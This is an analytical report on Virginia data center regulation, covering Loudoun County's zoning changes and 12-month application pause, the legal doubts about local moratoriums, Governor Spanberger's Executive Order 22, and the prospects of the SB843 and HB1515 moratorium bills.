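For about 25 years Loudoun let developers build data centers wherever its zoning allowed offices, with no vote by the board. On 18 March 2025 the supervisors voted 7–2 to change the zoning ordinance. Schneider and Stolley (2025) of the law firm Holland & Knight explained that a new data center now needs a special exception, with public hearings before both the planning commission and the board. According to McGuireWoods, the board exempted applications filed before 12 February 2025.

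This was Phase 1 of a longer review. Phase 2 covers the siting of data centers, substations, on-site power, battery storage, noise, building heights and parking, according to W.Media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026). The completion date for Phase 2 has slipped more than once. In March 2025, staff expected the work to take about 14 months. That September, Clifton reported in *Loudoun BOS approves Phase 2 of data center plan* that a final vote might come in December 2026. By July 2026, the target was spring 2027.

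These delays make SB843's three years look less excessive. Loudoun started its review in 2022 and will need about five years to finish both phases, and a statewide plan for the grid, transmission lines and costs is a bigger job. But Loudoun did most of its review while still accepting applications, so it did not need a pause to do the work.

### The July vote to study a pause

On 22 July 2026 Supervisor Juli Briskman, a Democrat from the Algonkian District, asked the board to stop processing data center applications until Phase 2 was finished. The board voted 6–1 to have staff study the idea and report back on 15 September with a legal analysis. The study was to cover substations, which connect data centers to high-voltage lines. W.Media reported that it would also cover site plans.

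Briskman said residents were tired of the noise and the look of the buildings, and worried about power lines, utility costs and air quality. Loudoun now has 53 million square feet of data centers, more than twice as much as in 2021. In States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026), she said data center revenue had fully funded the schools and paid for a $16 million crisis center. She also said the county had become "fiscally over reliant on data centers" and should diversify its economy.

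The only supervisor who voted no could not imagine Loudoun County avoiding a lawsuit if it adopted the pause, according to ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» рассматривает мораторий на новые ЦОД* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a report by the trade site Datacenter Dynamics.

### The projects that kept the old rules

The 2025 change grandfathered a group of projects, which can still go ahead under the old rules without a board vote. Briskman and Supervisor Laura TeKrony wanted to end that exemption. On 1 September 2026 the board postponed a decision. Members said they wanted to avoid lawsuits, and they asked the county attorney to review the proposal, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

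Loudoun County's proposal would have required 23 data center projects to meet new rules and go through hearings and a board vote, but the board could still have approved some or all of them. Fitzgerald and Yurrita (2026) overstated its effect when they wrote, in *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal that would have halted 23 data*, that it would have prevented the projects from moving forward.

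Three days later Phyllis Randall, who chairs the board, gave a smaller number. She said in a radio interview that 17 data centers had the grandfathered by-right status and "could come", according to *Audio*, lowkell's (2026) partial transcript for the political blog Blue Virginia. Neither account explains the difference. Most likely, the board exempted 23 in March 2025 and six have since started construction, dropped out or lost the status. The difference might also come from how each count handled campuses with several buildings.

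By either count, the grandfathered projects would add less than a tenth to the 253 data centers Randall said the county has. Randall said the projects were "many, many years" from getting power, so they may take a long time to open.

In October 2026, Amazon dropped its plan for data centers on a former George Washington University campus in Ashburn, ending a dispute with residents and elected officials without a change in the rules. Alnwick (2026), in *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*, reported that the decision avoided a lengthy legal battle. Her report came eight days after Perry released SB843, but nothing indicates that the bill influenced Amazon.

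### The 12-month pause

Loudoun County's board approved the pause on 17 November with seven votes in favor, one against and one abstention. The board backdated the 12-month pause to 15 September 2026, according to ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* (2026), so ten months were left when it voted. This would explain why *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026) reports ten months and *Loudoun County, U.S. Data Center Capital, Pauses New Data Center Projects* (Cornfield, 2026) reports 12.

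The backdating also avoids the rush for approvals that SB843 could set off, because applicants in Loudoun gained nothing by rushing to apply between the September meeting and the November vote.

The board said it wanted to give the county time to finish reviewing its rules. The pause applies to legislative applications, which the board decides by vote, according to EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación* (2026), a Spanish-language report. This is narrower than Briskman's July proposal, as reported by W.Media, because staff, not the board, decide site plans. The grandfathered projects can therefore continue through staff review.

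EcoPortal adds that the board may consider exceptions for applications related to the reliability of the grid. ServerNews lists 33 active applications in the county:

| Type of application | Number |
|---|---|
| Data center | 10 |
| Data center and substation together | 10 |
| Substation not solely for grid reliability | 12 |
| Substation for grid reliability | 1 |

Only one of the 33 applications clearly fits the exception, so the exception is narrow unless the board interprets it generously. The pause also affects more than future data centers. Twelve of the applications are for substations alone, and some of those probably serve data centers that are already approved. Staff could approve a grandfathered building's site plan, but if the building needs a new substation, it would still have to wait for the board to approve that.

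Neither EcoPortal nor ServerNews connects the vote with SB843, and the proposal for a local pause came almost three months before the bill. SB843 would take effect in July 2027, before Loudoun's pause ends that September. If the bill passed, the county would have to wait until July 2030, nearly four years after its own pause began, to approve the applications it had held back.

ServerNews reports that Loudoun County would need several more months to work through the backlog even without SB843. The county elects its supervisors in November 2027, and Randall plans to run again. Most votes on the delayed applications will probably come after that election, perhaps from a different board.

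### Why local pauses are legally doubtful

Before the July vote, County Attorney Leo Rogers told the supervisors that moratoriums are illegal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances, according to Venable. He cited Virginia Beach, which once delayed building permits during a water crisis, as a possible exception. He also said that the Supreme Court of Virginia had ruled against moratoriums in general, and that a pause probably could not cover applications that staff approve.

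Venable does not name the case, but it is very likely Board of Supervisors of Fairfax County v. Horne, from 1975. Fairfax had temporarily stopped accepting site plans and preliminary subdivision plats (drawings showing how an owner will divide land into lots) while it rewrote its plans and zoning. The court struck down the halt because state law required localities to process such plans. Under Dillon's Rule, they needed stated or implied power from the General Assembly to suspend that duty, and they had none.

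Horne is a serious obstacle to a pause on site plans. An owner who meets the written rules is entitled to approval, so a county that refuses to review the plan is withholding something it owes. But a board may refuse a rezoning or special exception, so a pause on those applications delays a decision that could have gone against the owner anyway. This distinction fits Rogers's advice and probably explains why the November pause covers only legislative applications.

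Boards can't delay those decisions forever, because section 15.2-2286 of the Virginia Code generally gives them no more than 12 months to act on a rezoning request unless the applicant agrees to wait. A landowner who applied in June 2026 could demand a decision by June 2027, three months before Loudoun's pause ends. One who applied in October 2026 could demand a decision by October 2027, when the county may still be working through its backlog.

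At the November meeting, a Data Center Coalition representative warned that an abrupt change of course would create uncertainty, lead to lawsuits and disrupt investment plans, according to ServerNews.

A lawsuit over a legislative application might not gain a developer much. A court could order the board to vote, but the board could then vote no, and courts usually defer to such decisions if the board has a reasonable basis. The case might also outlast the pause, and few developers want to sue a board whose votes they need a few months later. Developers with site plans have much more to gain from suing, as do grandfathered owners if the board takes away their exemption.

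SB843 would avoid the problem in Horne, because Dillon's Rule limits localities and not the General Assembly.

### What other localities have done

Loudoun was not the first Virginia locality to pause. Fluvanna County, near Charlottesville, adopted a moratorium in September 2025 while it considered zoning changes. At least four other localities took some action in the summer and fall of 2026:

| Locality | Date | Action |
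|---|---|---|
| Front Royal, in Warren County | June 2026 | Moratorium; by late July the town was drafting a ban in all zoning districts |
| Chesapeake | July 2026 | Eight-month delay in reviewing applications while the city amends its plan |
| Suffolk | By late July 2026 | Pause on new applications during a review of the rules |
| Prince William County | September 2026 | End of by-right approval |

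Venable attributes the June moratorium to "Front Royal/Warren County", so it is unclear whether the county government adopted its own. Michelle Ueltschi of the Chesapeake Climate Action Fund said Chesapeake's delay could be a model for other localities and state lawmakers, but urged the city not to accept "half-measures" on diesel and gas generators.

A county can also slow data centers without pausing them, and Prince William has done so twice. In July 2026 its supervisors voted 8–0 against a change to the county's long-range plan that would have opened the way for the Dulles South Innovation Center. WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* describes a campus of nearly 2,000 acres with 43 million square feet of data centers, about four-fifths of the data center space Loudoun has. The board held a five-hour hearing before the vote and needed no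 new legal authority to refuse the change.

On 22 September the same board voted unanimously to end automatic approvals (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). Until then, developers could build data centers by right in the county's overlay district. Amending zoning is legally safer than imposing a moratorium because the General Assembly has clearly given localities the power to do it. It is also slower, since zoning changes need notice and hearings, and developers can file in the meantime.

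In April 2024 Prince William County's Sustainability Commission, which advises the county supervisors, urged them to examine ways to pause data center approvals until they could analyze the centers' combined effects, including on the county's climate goals. The commission recalled that advice in its *Sustainability Commission Recommedations for a Strategic Framework to Mitigate Data Center Impacts* (2026).

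Virginia's two largest data center counties have both ended by-right approval, so new projects there already need a board vote. In those counties, SB843 would mainly stop the boards from approving them. It would also stop any grandfathered project that still lacked a site plan, which Loudoun has so far been reluctant to do itself. The bill would change more in places that still allow data centers by right, such as the site of the Hanover County project where the environmental groups held their November event.

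Boards have sometimes postponed development votes instead. After the 2023 election, Prince William supervisors considered putting off such votes until the new board took office. DCist's *Prince William County Supervisors Reject Development Moratorium* reported that Supervisor Jeanine Lawson called these halts routine in the county and its neighbors. The board rejected the idea and later that year approved the Digital Gateway, a now-defunct project that Lawson's supporters had hoped to delay.

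### Randall and Reid on who is responsible

In the September interview, more than five weeks before SB843's release, Randall traced Loudoun's problems to 2000. Companies such as AOL had left fiber-optic cable in the ground, and the county had plenty of land and water. The zoning administrator at the time decided that data centers could be built by-right wherever offices could. Randall called this "the big mistake", because data centers are industrial sites and the decision allowed them close to homes.

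Delegate David Reid, a Democrat who represents part of Loudoun, responded to Phyllis Randall in an op-ed. He objected to her efforts to direct attention toward the General Assembly and an unelected official from 26 years earlier, according to All Virginia News' summary, *David Reid Responds to Phyllis Randall on Data Center Responsibilities* (15 October 2026). The summary gives few details of his argument and does not mention SB843.

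The facts support Reid on the location of data centers. A county official made the ruling, and the supervisors could have overridden it at any time by amending the zoning. In 2021, Briskman proposed restricting the areas open to data centers, but the board did not end by-right approval until March 2025, and much of the doubling in floor space happened during those years. Blue Virginia called it "absurd" to blame the current supervisors for decisions made decades before they took office. That defense is fair for 2000 but not for 2021, because Randall has chaired the board since 2016.

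Randall has a better case on electricity and costs. The state created the sales tax exemption that helped bring the industry to Virginia, and the SCC decides how utilities recover the cost of serving it. Prince William County's *Sustainability Legislation* (2026) says local governments have "very limited tools" to manage data centers' effects on the environment, the grid, noise and costs, and need the state's permission to do more. That claim is weakest on noise, because a county that requires a special exception can attach noise conditions or refuse the project.

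The supervisors were also slow to act because stopping by-right projects would have cost the county revenue that was holding down homeowners' taxes, while residents near the sites bore most of the nuisance. Neither official mentioned this in their reported remarks. The General Assembly faced a similar choice when it kept the sales tax exemption.

### A state ban or more power for counties

In August 2026, two months before SB843, Spotsylvania County's supervisors voted 4–2 to urge Governor Spanberger to enact a statewide moratorium so that Virginia could study the industry's future. On 14 August, Prince William Supervisor Kenny Boddye asked the state to give local governments explicit authority to defer decisions on "high-resource-demand industrial projects" while they study water, power and air quality. Kiser (2026) reported both requests in *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority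 to Pause High-Demand Projects*.

Spotsylvania's vote is the closest any board has come to asking for something like SB843. The vote came before the bill existed, so it was not an endorsement, and the board addressed the governor, not the legislature. The supervisors who voted yes did not necessarily want a three-year pause.

Boddye said he would try to add his request to the county's legislative agenda, the list of changes it seeks from the General Assembly. His proposal covers any industrial project that needs a lot of power or water, which partly addresses the industry's complaint that lawmakers single out data centers. The proposal would remove the obstacle in Horne if it let counties defer site plans, but if it covered only rezonings and special exceptions, it would mostly give boards more time for decisions they can already postpone for months or refuse.

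Kiser also describes Boddye's ties to the industry. Data center developers and landowners have given large sums to his campaigns, and he abstained on the Digital Gateway in 2023. He is director of government affairs for a development firm that is marketing a data center site in West Virginia. More recently, he has supported higher taxes on large electricity users and voted against other very large projects. His record is mixed, and the case for local authority doesn't depend on who proposed it.

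A county has good reasons to want the power to pause data center projects itself while opposing a state ban. Loudoun can end its own pause early, extend it, or make an exception for a substation that would protect nearby homes from power cuts. Under SB843, it could not approve even a well-sited project until July 2030, even if it finished its new rules in the spring of 2027.

A board that can approve a project also has bargaining power. In many rezonings, developers offer proffers, which are binding promises such as quieter cooling equipment, wider buffers or money for roads. Developers have little reason to offer anything to a board that legally cannot approve their project. A local pause preserves that bargaining power because developers know the board can lift the pause.

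Revenue matters too, especially to counties that want their first data centers. McGuireWoods' *Data Center Industry Sees Increased State-Level Legislative Efforts in Virginia* (January 2024) reported that Louisa, Henrico and Frederick counties were cutting taxes or creating new zoning classifications to attract the industry. Frederick has since become more cautious, and by July 2026 had told its staff to draft a change ending by-right approval. Goochland, by contrast, set up its technology overlay district to attract data centers. SB843 would apply equally to all these counties, whether or not they want more data centers.

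A county that pauses data center development on its own, however, risks a lawsuit and may lose projects and tax revenue to its neighbors, and it could still get the new transmission lines. Even a board that values local control therefore has some reason to prefer a statewide moratorium, which would also spare supervisors a vote that would anger either residents or landowners.

The General Assembly could instead authorize each locality to pause applications, including site plans, for a limited time. Loudoun would then have a much stronger legal basis for a pause, and Goochland could go on approving projects. But this would do little for the Goochland residents who asked the legislature for a moratorium, because the board they distrust would decide whether to pause.

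## The governor and the General Assembly

Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, opposes a statewide moratorium, and legislators could override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. She stated her position in July and August 2026, before Perry released SB843, so she was responding to the idea of a moratorium and not to the bill's terms. The bill would first have to pass the General Assembly, which has passed no more than a quarter of recent data center bills, none of them nearly as drastic.

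### Spanberger's case against a moratorium

In June, during the fight over the sales tax exemption, Spanberger backed the House's budget proposal. It included an "expansive" data center commission that would report by 1 November, according to Virginia Business' *Spanberger backs House budget, but data center tax fight divides Democrats* (2026). The commission was a mild response to the complaint that Virginia had no plan for data centers, since approvals would have continued while it prepared its report.

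She was more explicit in a Politico interview in July, days after she approved the budget and its new electricity tax. She defended the industry as critical to Virginia's economy and the country's lead in technology. The Washington Examiner's *Spanberger draws a hard line on data center bans* (2026) quotes her describing data center bans as "walking away from the table". In *Gov. Spanberger’s Clarion Comments on Data Centers’ Benefits*, Steidler, who shares her view of moratoriums, described her as "respectful but blunt" toward the progressives who want them.

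Later that month she urged state regulators to make data centers pay for the transmission lines they require (Virginia Governor's Office, *Governor Spanberger Calls on Data Centers to Pay for New Transmission Infrastructure*, 2026). The SCC issued its order on 31 July. The order also applies to other large customers whose projects need new lines (Fox 5 DC, *Virginia orders data centers to pay for new transmission infrastructure*). It gave Spanberger an example of the state protecting households without stopping construction.

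Speaking in Northern Virginia in August, the governor said some localities did not welcome data centers and a few had created moratoriums, while others still had projects under way. "That is a local choice," she said, according to FOX 5 DC. She saw the state's job as working with the General Assembly to set high standards.

That choice is more limited than it sounds. According to FOX 5 DC, Loudoun's supervisors said at the time that Virginia law did not let them impose a moratorium on new applications. The pause they adopted in November covers only applications that the board decides by vote. A governor who wants localities to decide has a good reason to support a bill that lets them pause applications.

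The argument for local choice is stronger for siting than for grid costs. A county board can judge whether a site is too close to a school. But when it approves a data center campus, Dominion's customers in other counties help pay for the shared grid, and they can't vote for its members.

### The September plan

On 18 September, Spanberger signed Executive Order 22, the first step in a larger package of data center rules (Heckt, 2026, *Spanberger presents slate of data center regulation proposals*). *Executive Order 22 (2026)* (Virginia Governor's Office, 2026) calls the package the Data Center Accountability Framework. Its five aims are openness with communities, environmental protection, lower costs for other customers, clean and reliable power, and better jobs. The order describes data centers as "an important part of Virginia's economy" and assumes that growth will continue.

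All Virginia News' *Spanberger’s EO 22 Rewrites Virginia’s Data-Center Rules Without Declaring a Moratorium* (2026) goes through the order's main measures:

- **Secrecy:** State agencies under the governor may not sign or require new nondisclosure agreements that hide a project's public incentives, resource needs or effects on the community.
- **State help:** The order restricts site-preparation aid and faster permitting for new data centers that expect to need at least 25 megawatts.
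- **Local toolkit:** The state's chief energy officer has 120 days to publish model questions for localities to ask developers about power, water, noise, traffic and generators.
- **Noise:** Agencies must speed up work on state noise rules for data centers.
- **Generators:** Agencies must review the combined effects of backup generators, including where many of them stand close together.
- **Water:** Virginia Energy, a state agency, must set criteria for identifying places where cooling water is scarce. The order already designates the Eastern Virginia Groundwater Management Area as one. Agencies must also explore the use of reclaimed water and waste heat.
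- **Costs:** The chief energy officer must work with utilities, the SCC and PJM to shield households from the cost of infrastructure for data centers.
- **Jobs:** The order calls for standards on local hiring, contractors and apprenticeships.

The order also creates a task force on the risks of AI.

Spanberger needs the General Assembly to pass her other proposals. These would ban nondisclosure agreements between localities and developers, tighten environmental rules and make the industry bear more of its costs, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy* (2026). They would also end by-right approval for data centers above 25 megawatts.

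The local secrecy ban probably matters more than the state one. John Fishwick, a former US attorney, noted that local governments often negotiate with developers themselves, and the order does not bind them. A rule that covers only state agencies would do little for residents of Botetourt County, who complained that their board had worked on the Google project without public input.

The order's limits on state help would not stop a project either. A developer in Ashburn mostly needs land, power and local approval, and it can prepare its own site. A rural county would lose more if it had hoped to use state money to prepare an industrial park for its first data center.

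The 120-day deadline for the toolkit is 16 January 2027, just as the session begins. Localities will therefore start asking better questions at about the time legislators decide whether to let them approve data centers.

Some supporters of a pause found the plan useful but too weak. The Southwest Virginia Data Center Transparency Alliance welcomed the order but noted that it would not stop projects already underway, and asked for a special session and a moratorium. Virginia Mercury's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (2026) attributes the new moratorium bills partly to the feeling that Spanberger's plan doesn't go far enough.

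The General Assembly could pass both the governor's rules and a pause. Her plan could improve conditions around existing data centers, which SB843 would not do. Its main weakness is that approvals will continue while legislators write the rules. Fishwick pointed out that the wording of new laws will determine whether they apply to projects already under way. If her bills exempt those projects, developers will have the same reason to hurry that SB843 gives them.

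### What the governor can do with a bill

The governor can sign a bill, veto it or send it back with amendments. If she does nothing, it becomes law without her signature. Legislators take up her vetoes and amendments at a short "reconvened" session, held on the sixth Wednesday after the regular session ends.

An override needs two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, and those votes must include a majority of all elected members. With everyone present, that means 27 of 40 senators and 67 of 100 delegates. Democrats began 2026 with 21 senators and 64 delegates. Even if all of them voted to override their own governor, they would need votes from six Republican senators and three Republican delegates.

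Spanberger could also return SB843 with amendments. She could shorten the pause to one year, add a 25-megawatt threshold, or replace the statewide ban with a provision letting localities pause applications themselves. A simple majority in each chamber could accept her version. If legislators rejected it, they would need a two-thirds vote to enact the original bill. Otherwise the original bill would go back to her, and she could veto it with no further chance of an override.

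Spanberger issued more vetoes in May 2026, after the reconvened session, according to Virginia Governor's Office (2026). She has also vetoed a major bill from a legislature her own party controls. Virginia Business reported that she rejected a plan for a retail cannabis market in May, but that by mid-June the state again looked likely to create one. A veto can therefore be a stage in a negotiation. Later in June, the General Assembly accepted every change she proposed to the state budget, according to Virginia Governor's Office's *Governor Spanberger Celebrates Record Education, Healthcare, & Housing Investments in Final Budget* (2026).

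### The legislators who matter most

Senate Majority Leader Scott Surovell, a Democrat from Fairfax County, has influence over the Senate's agenda and, as chair of the legislature's Commission on Electric Utility Regulation (2026), over electricity policy. The commission's vice chair is Delegate Terry Kilgore of far southwestern Virginia, who leads the House Republicans. The parts of SB843 on the SCC, grid connections and on-site generation fall within the commission's subject.

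In the House, Speaker Don Scott, a Democrat from Portsmouth, assigns bills to committees. By custom the speaker also chairs the Rules Committee, which set HB1515 aside in February 2026. Senator Louise Lucas of Portsmouth and Delegate Luke Torian of Prince William County, also Democrats, control the money committees in their chambers. Either committee could ask for the bill if its members worried about the cost.

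These leaders' recent disputes over data centers have mostly concerned money. Lucas led the unsuccessful effort to end the sales tax exemption, while House Democrats defended it. She also sponsored SB253, which Royal Examiner's *Data Center Bills Dominated This Year’s General Assembly. Here’s What Passed* (2026) lists under distribution costs. It passed in the same session in which Perry's own bill on costs failed. The two bills were different, but Lucas also chairs the committee that writes the budget, which probably helped hers.

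Democrats have begun to worry about the politics of data centers. In August 2026 Senator Mike Jones, who represents part of the Richmond area, called them a weakness for his party. "We're allowing Republican legislators to lead the argument on this," he told the Commonwealth Times, according to Axios' *Virginia's data center backlash spills into midterms* (2026). Jones planned a bill to stop local officials from signing nondisclosure agreements with developers, an idea Spanberger included in her September plan. He did not propose a moratorium.

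The Republican he most likely had in mind is Senator Glen Sturtevant, who had already asked Spanberger to halt approvals by executive order and on 8 September released an advertisement calling for an immediate moratorium. Sturtevant's moratorium would start sooner than the one in Perry's SB843, which would not begin until July 2027. It would probably do less in practice, though, because a governor can direct state agencies but can't suspend a county's zoning powers.

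Delegate Michael Webert of Fauquier County is another Republican who has worked with the bill's sponsors. He joined Perry and Roem in January 2025 to present their set of data center bills, according to Cardinal News. Those bills would have regulated the industry's growth without halting it, so his involvement is weak evidence of how he would vote on a pause.

Delegate John McAuliff, a Democrat, represents western Loudoun and part of Fauquier, where his district overlaps Perry's. He made data centers a main issue in his 2025 campaign, when he took the seat from a Republican. Cardinal News (2026) covered his HB503 among that year's data center bills. As with Webert, his support for stricter rules doesn't mean he supports a three-year pause in approvals.

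Labor unions give many Democrats a reason to oppose the moratorium. Axios, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that unions were warning politicians not to block projects that create construction jobs, including Google's campuses in Chesterfield. A Democrat in a suburban district could easily face pressure from both unions and homeowners angry about data centers.

### HB1515 and the other moratorium bills

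SB843 will compete with other bills. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reported in October that lawmakers had filed "a slate of bills" to halt data center development, including Perry's. Committees often combine bills on the same subject, so the sponsors may end up negotiating over a single text.

Delegate Irene Shin, a Democrat from Fairfax County, had already introduced a moratorium bill, HB1515, in January 2026. The House Rules Committee postponed it to the 2027 session on 6 February, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1515* (2026). The committee acted by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. Legislators often use postponement to kill a bill without voting it down, but HB1515 remains formally available.

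| | HB1515 | SB843 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Delegate Shin | Senators Perry and Roem |
| Latest end date | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2030 |
| Could it end sooner? | Yes, once utilities have met all pending data center connection requests | No such clause reported |
| Local approvals | Stops final approval | Stops approval |
| State permits and certificates | Not covered | Covered |

The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1515* (2026) would end the pause when all pending requests had been fulfilled or on 1 July 2028, whichever came first. When Shin introduced the bill, the pause could have lasted up to two years. If legislators passed the same text in 2027, it would normally take effect that July, and the pause would last at most one year, compared with three under SB843.

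HB1515's link to connection requests would probably never matter, because utilities could not clear their backlog by July 2028. The wording also makes an early end harder, because the bill doesn't limit "all pending requests" to those that existed on a particular day. New requests could keep arriving, and one slow project anywhere in Virginia might keep the pause in force.

The link has some value as an argument for the pause, because anyone can check that utilities have promised more power than they can deliver. SB843's three-year term is a rougher guess at how long planning will take.

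HB1515 is much easier to defend as a temporary measure than SB843, because a pause of a year or less would delay most developers only slightly. The DEQ and the SCC could also still issue permits for projects with local approval. For both reasons, the bill would hold back much less demand for electricity. Legislators who want to vote for a pause without angering the governor or the unions too much may prefer Shin's bill, perhaps with a later end date.

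### What happened to milder bills

Site assessments are an example of how slowly the General Assembly has moved. In 2025 it passed HB1601, Delegate Josh Thomas's bill to require developers of very large facilities to study noise at nearby homes and schools before a county approved the projects. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it. He had said that year that localities, not the General Assembly, should decide how and where to approve data centers. Spanberger now says much the same about moratoriums.

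The idea came back in 2026. By March, according to DLA Piper (2026), Roem's SB94 and HB153, a House bill on siting, were in a conference committee to settle differences between the chambers. Spanberger then signed SB94, which requires a site assessment, including a sound study, before certain local approvals. As described in Beveridge & Diamond's *Environmental Highlights from Virginia's 2026 Legislative Session*, the final law omits the rule that had made SB94 controversial, which would have confined data centers to industrial land.

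It took two sessions and a change of governor to require a noise study. The result is closer to the studies the Data Center Coalition recommended in January than to the zoning rule Roem first proposed. If the legislature would not accept a zoning restriction in 2026, a three-year moratorium will be very hard to pass in 2027.

Perry's own record is even less encouraging. Her SB339 would have directed the SCC to consider the transmission costs that data centers cause. It and its House companion, HB658, failed, according to Virginia Conservation Network. Piedmont Environmental Council argued in *Data Center Reform is at the Finish Line* that SB339 and another bill, SB619, would make large users pay for the new power lines they need. SB339 was a narrow bill about household costs, one of the most popular causes in the debate, but it failed in a legislature led by Perry's party.

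Five months after the session, the SCC ordered part of what she had wanted, despite the defeat. Some legislators may have preferred to leave a technical question about rates to the commission. They can't leave the moratorium in SB843 to an agency, because no state agency has the power to stop every locality from approving data centers.

Data center bills in general also have a low passage rate. Only four of about 20 survived the 2025 session, or about 20%, according to Cardinal News. That year 46% of all bills passed, judging by the totals in Williams Mullen's *2025 Virginia General Assembly Summary of Energy & Data Center Bills* (2025). In 2026, about 25% of data center bills passed, by MultiState's count. These rates are only a rough guide, because legislators often file several versions of one idea and expect most of them to fail.

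Events since the regular session ended have been more encouraging for Perry than these votes. The state has imposed a new tax on data centers, Loudoun's supervisors have paused applications, and hundreds of people have rallied in Richmond. A senator who thought a moratorium was extreme in February 2026 might think differently a year later. But SB843 will probably not become law as written, because it would need a very large shift in both chambers and either a change of mind by Spanberger or a bipartisan vote to override her.

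### SB843's path in 2027

Virginia's General Assembly holds short sessions in odd-numbered years. The 2027 session should open on 13 January and, if it runs for the usual 46 days, end on 27 February.

| Step | Likely date | What SB843 needs |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | January or early February | A majority of those voting |
| Senate floor | By about 9 February | 21 votes if all 40 senators vote, or a tie broken by the lieutenant governor |
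| House committee and floor | February | A committee majority, then 51 votes if all 100 delegates vote |
| Final text | By 27 February | Agreement between the two chambers |
| Governor | By 29 March | Her signature, or no action |
| Reconvened session | 7 April | A majority to accept her amendments, or two-thirds to override a veto |
| Moratorium begins | 1 July | |

The bill is most likely to fail at its first committee vote. The Senate's Local Government Committee usually handles zoning bills, but SB843 also covers utilities and environmental permits, so other committees may also review it. Each extra referral uses up days in a short session and gives opponents another chance to stop the bill.

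Legislators can't postpone SB843 as they did HB1515. Virginia allows a committee to carry a bill over from an even year to an odd one, but not from an odd year to an even one, because voters elect a new House in between. The committee would have to advance SB843, reject it or let it die without a vote. Perry could file it again for 2028 but would need to change its dates.

If the Senate passed the bill, it would probably be harder to pass in the House. Speaker Scott could send it to the Rules Committee, where HB1515 has been since January 2026. House Democrats also sided with Spanberger on keeping the sales tax exemption, and they may not want to force her to veto a bill from her own party a few months before an election.

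All 40 Senate seats and all 100 House seats are on the ballot in November 2027. Senators last faced voters in 2023, before the recent jump in opposition to data centers. The timing helps the bill in one way, because the moratorium would begin four months before the election. Residents could see hearings on unpopular projects stop that summer, and incumbents could take credit, while counties would not lose much tax revenue for years.

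Legislators can also appeal to the same voters without voting for SB843, by supporting the governor's rules, a ban on local secrecy agreements or a study. Sturtevant's advertisement makes this harder for Democrats in close races, since a Republican opponent could promise a complete halt. Some of these Democrats may therefore want to be on record voting for a moratorium, even if they expect Spanberger to veto it.

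If SB843 became law, the newly elected legislature could also shorten, extend or repeal the moratorium from January 2028. Virginia's governors can't serve consecutive terms, so Spanberger will leave office in January 2030, about six months before the moratorium would end. Her successor would inherit the backlog of applications and whatever plan the state had written by then.

### Proposals in Congress

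In September, Heckt (2026) reported in *Virginia's federal lawmakers lock in on regulating data centers* that two Virginia Democrats, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, had introduced federal legislation aimed at the data center industry. Warner wants companies to disclose more about data center deals and would make some federal tax benefits depend on new standards. According to Axios, he had stopped short of supporting a moratorium. Bert Mizusawa, his Republican opponent in the November Senate race, criticized Warner's past support for the industry and opposed data center sprawl.

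A federal tax condition would not stop a project that a Virginia county wanted to approve, but unlike SB843, it would still apply if the developer built in Ohio or Georgia instead.
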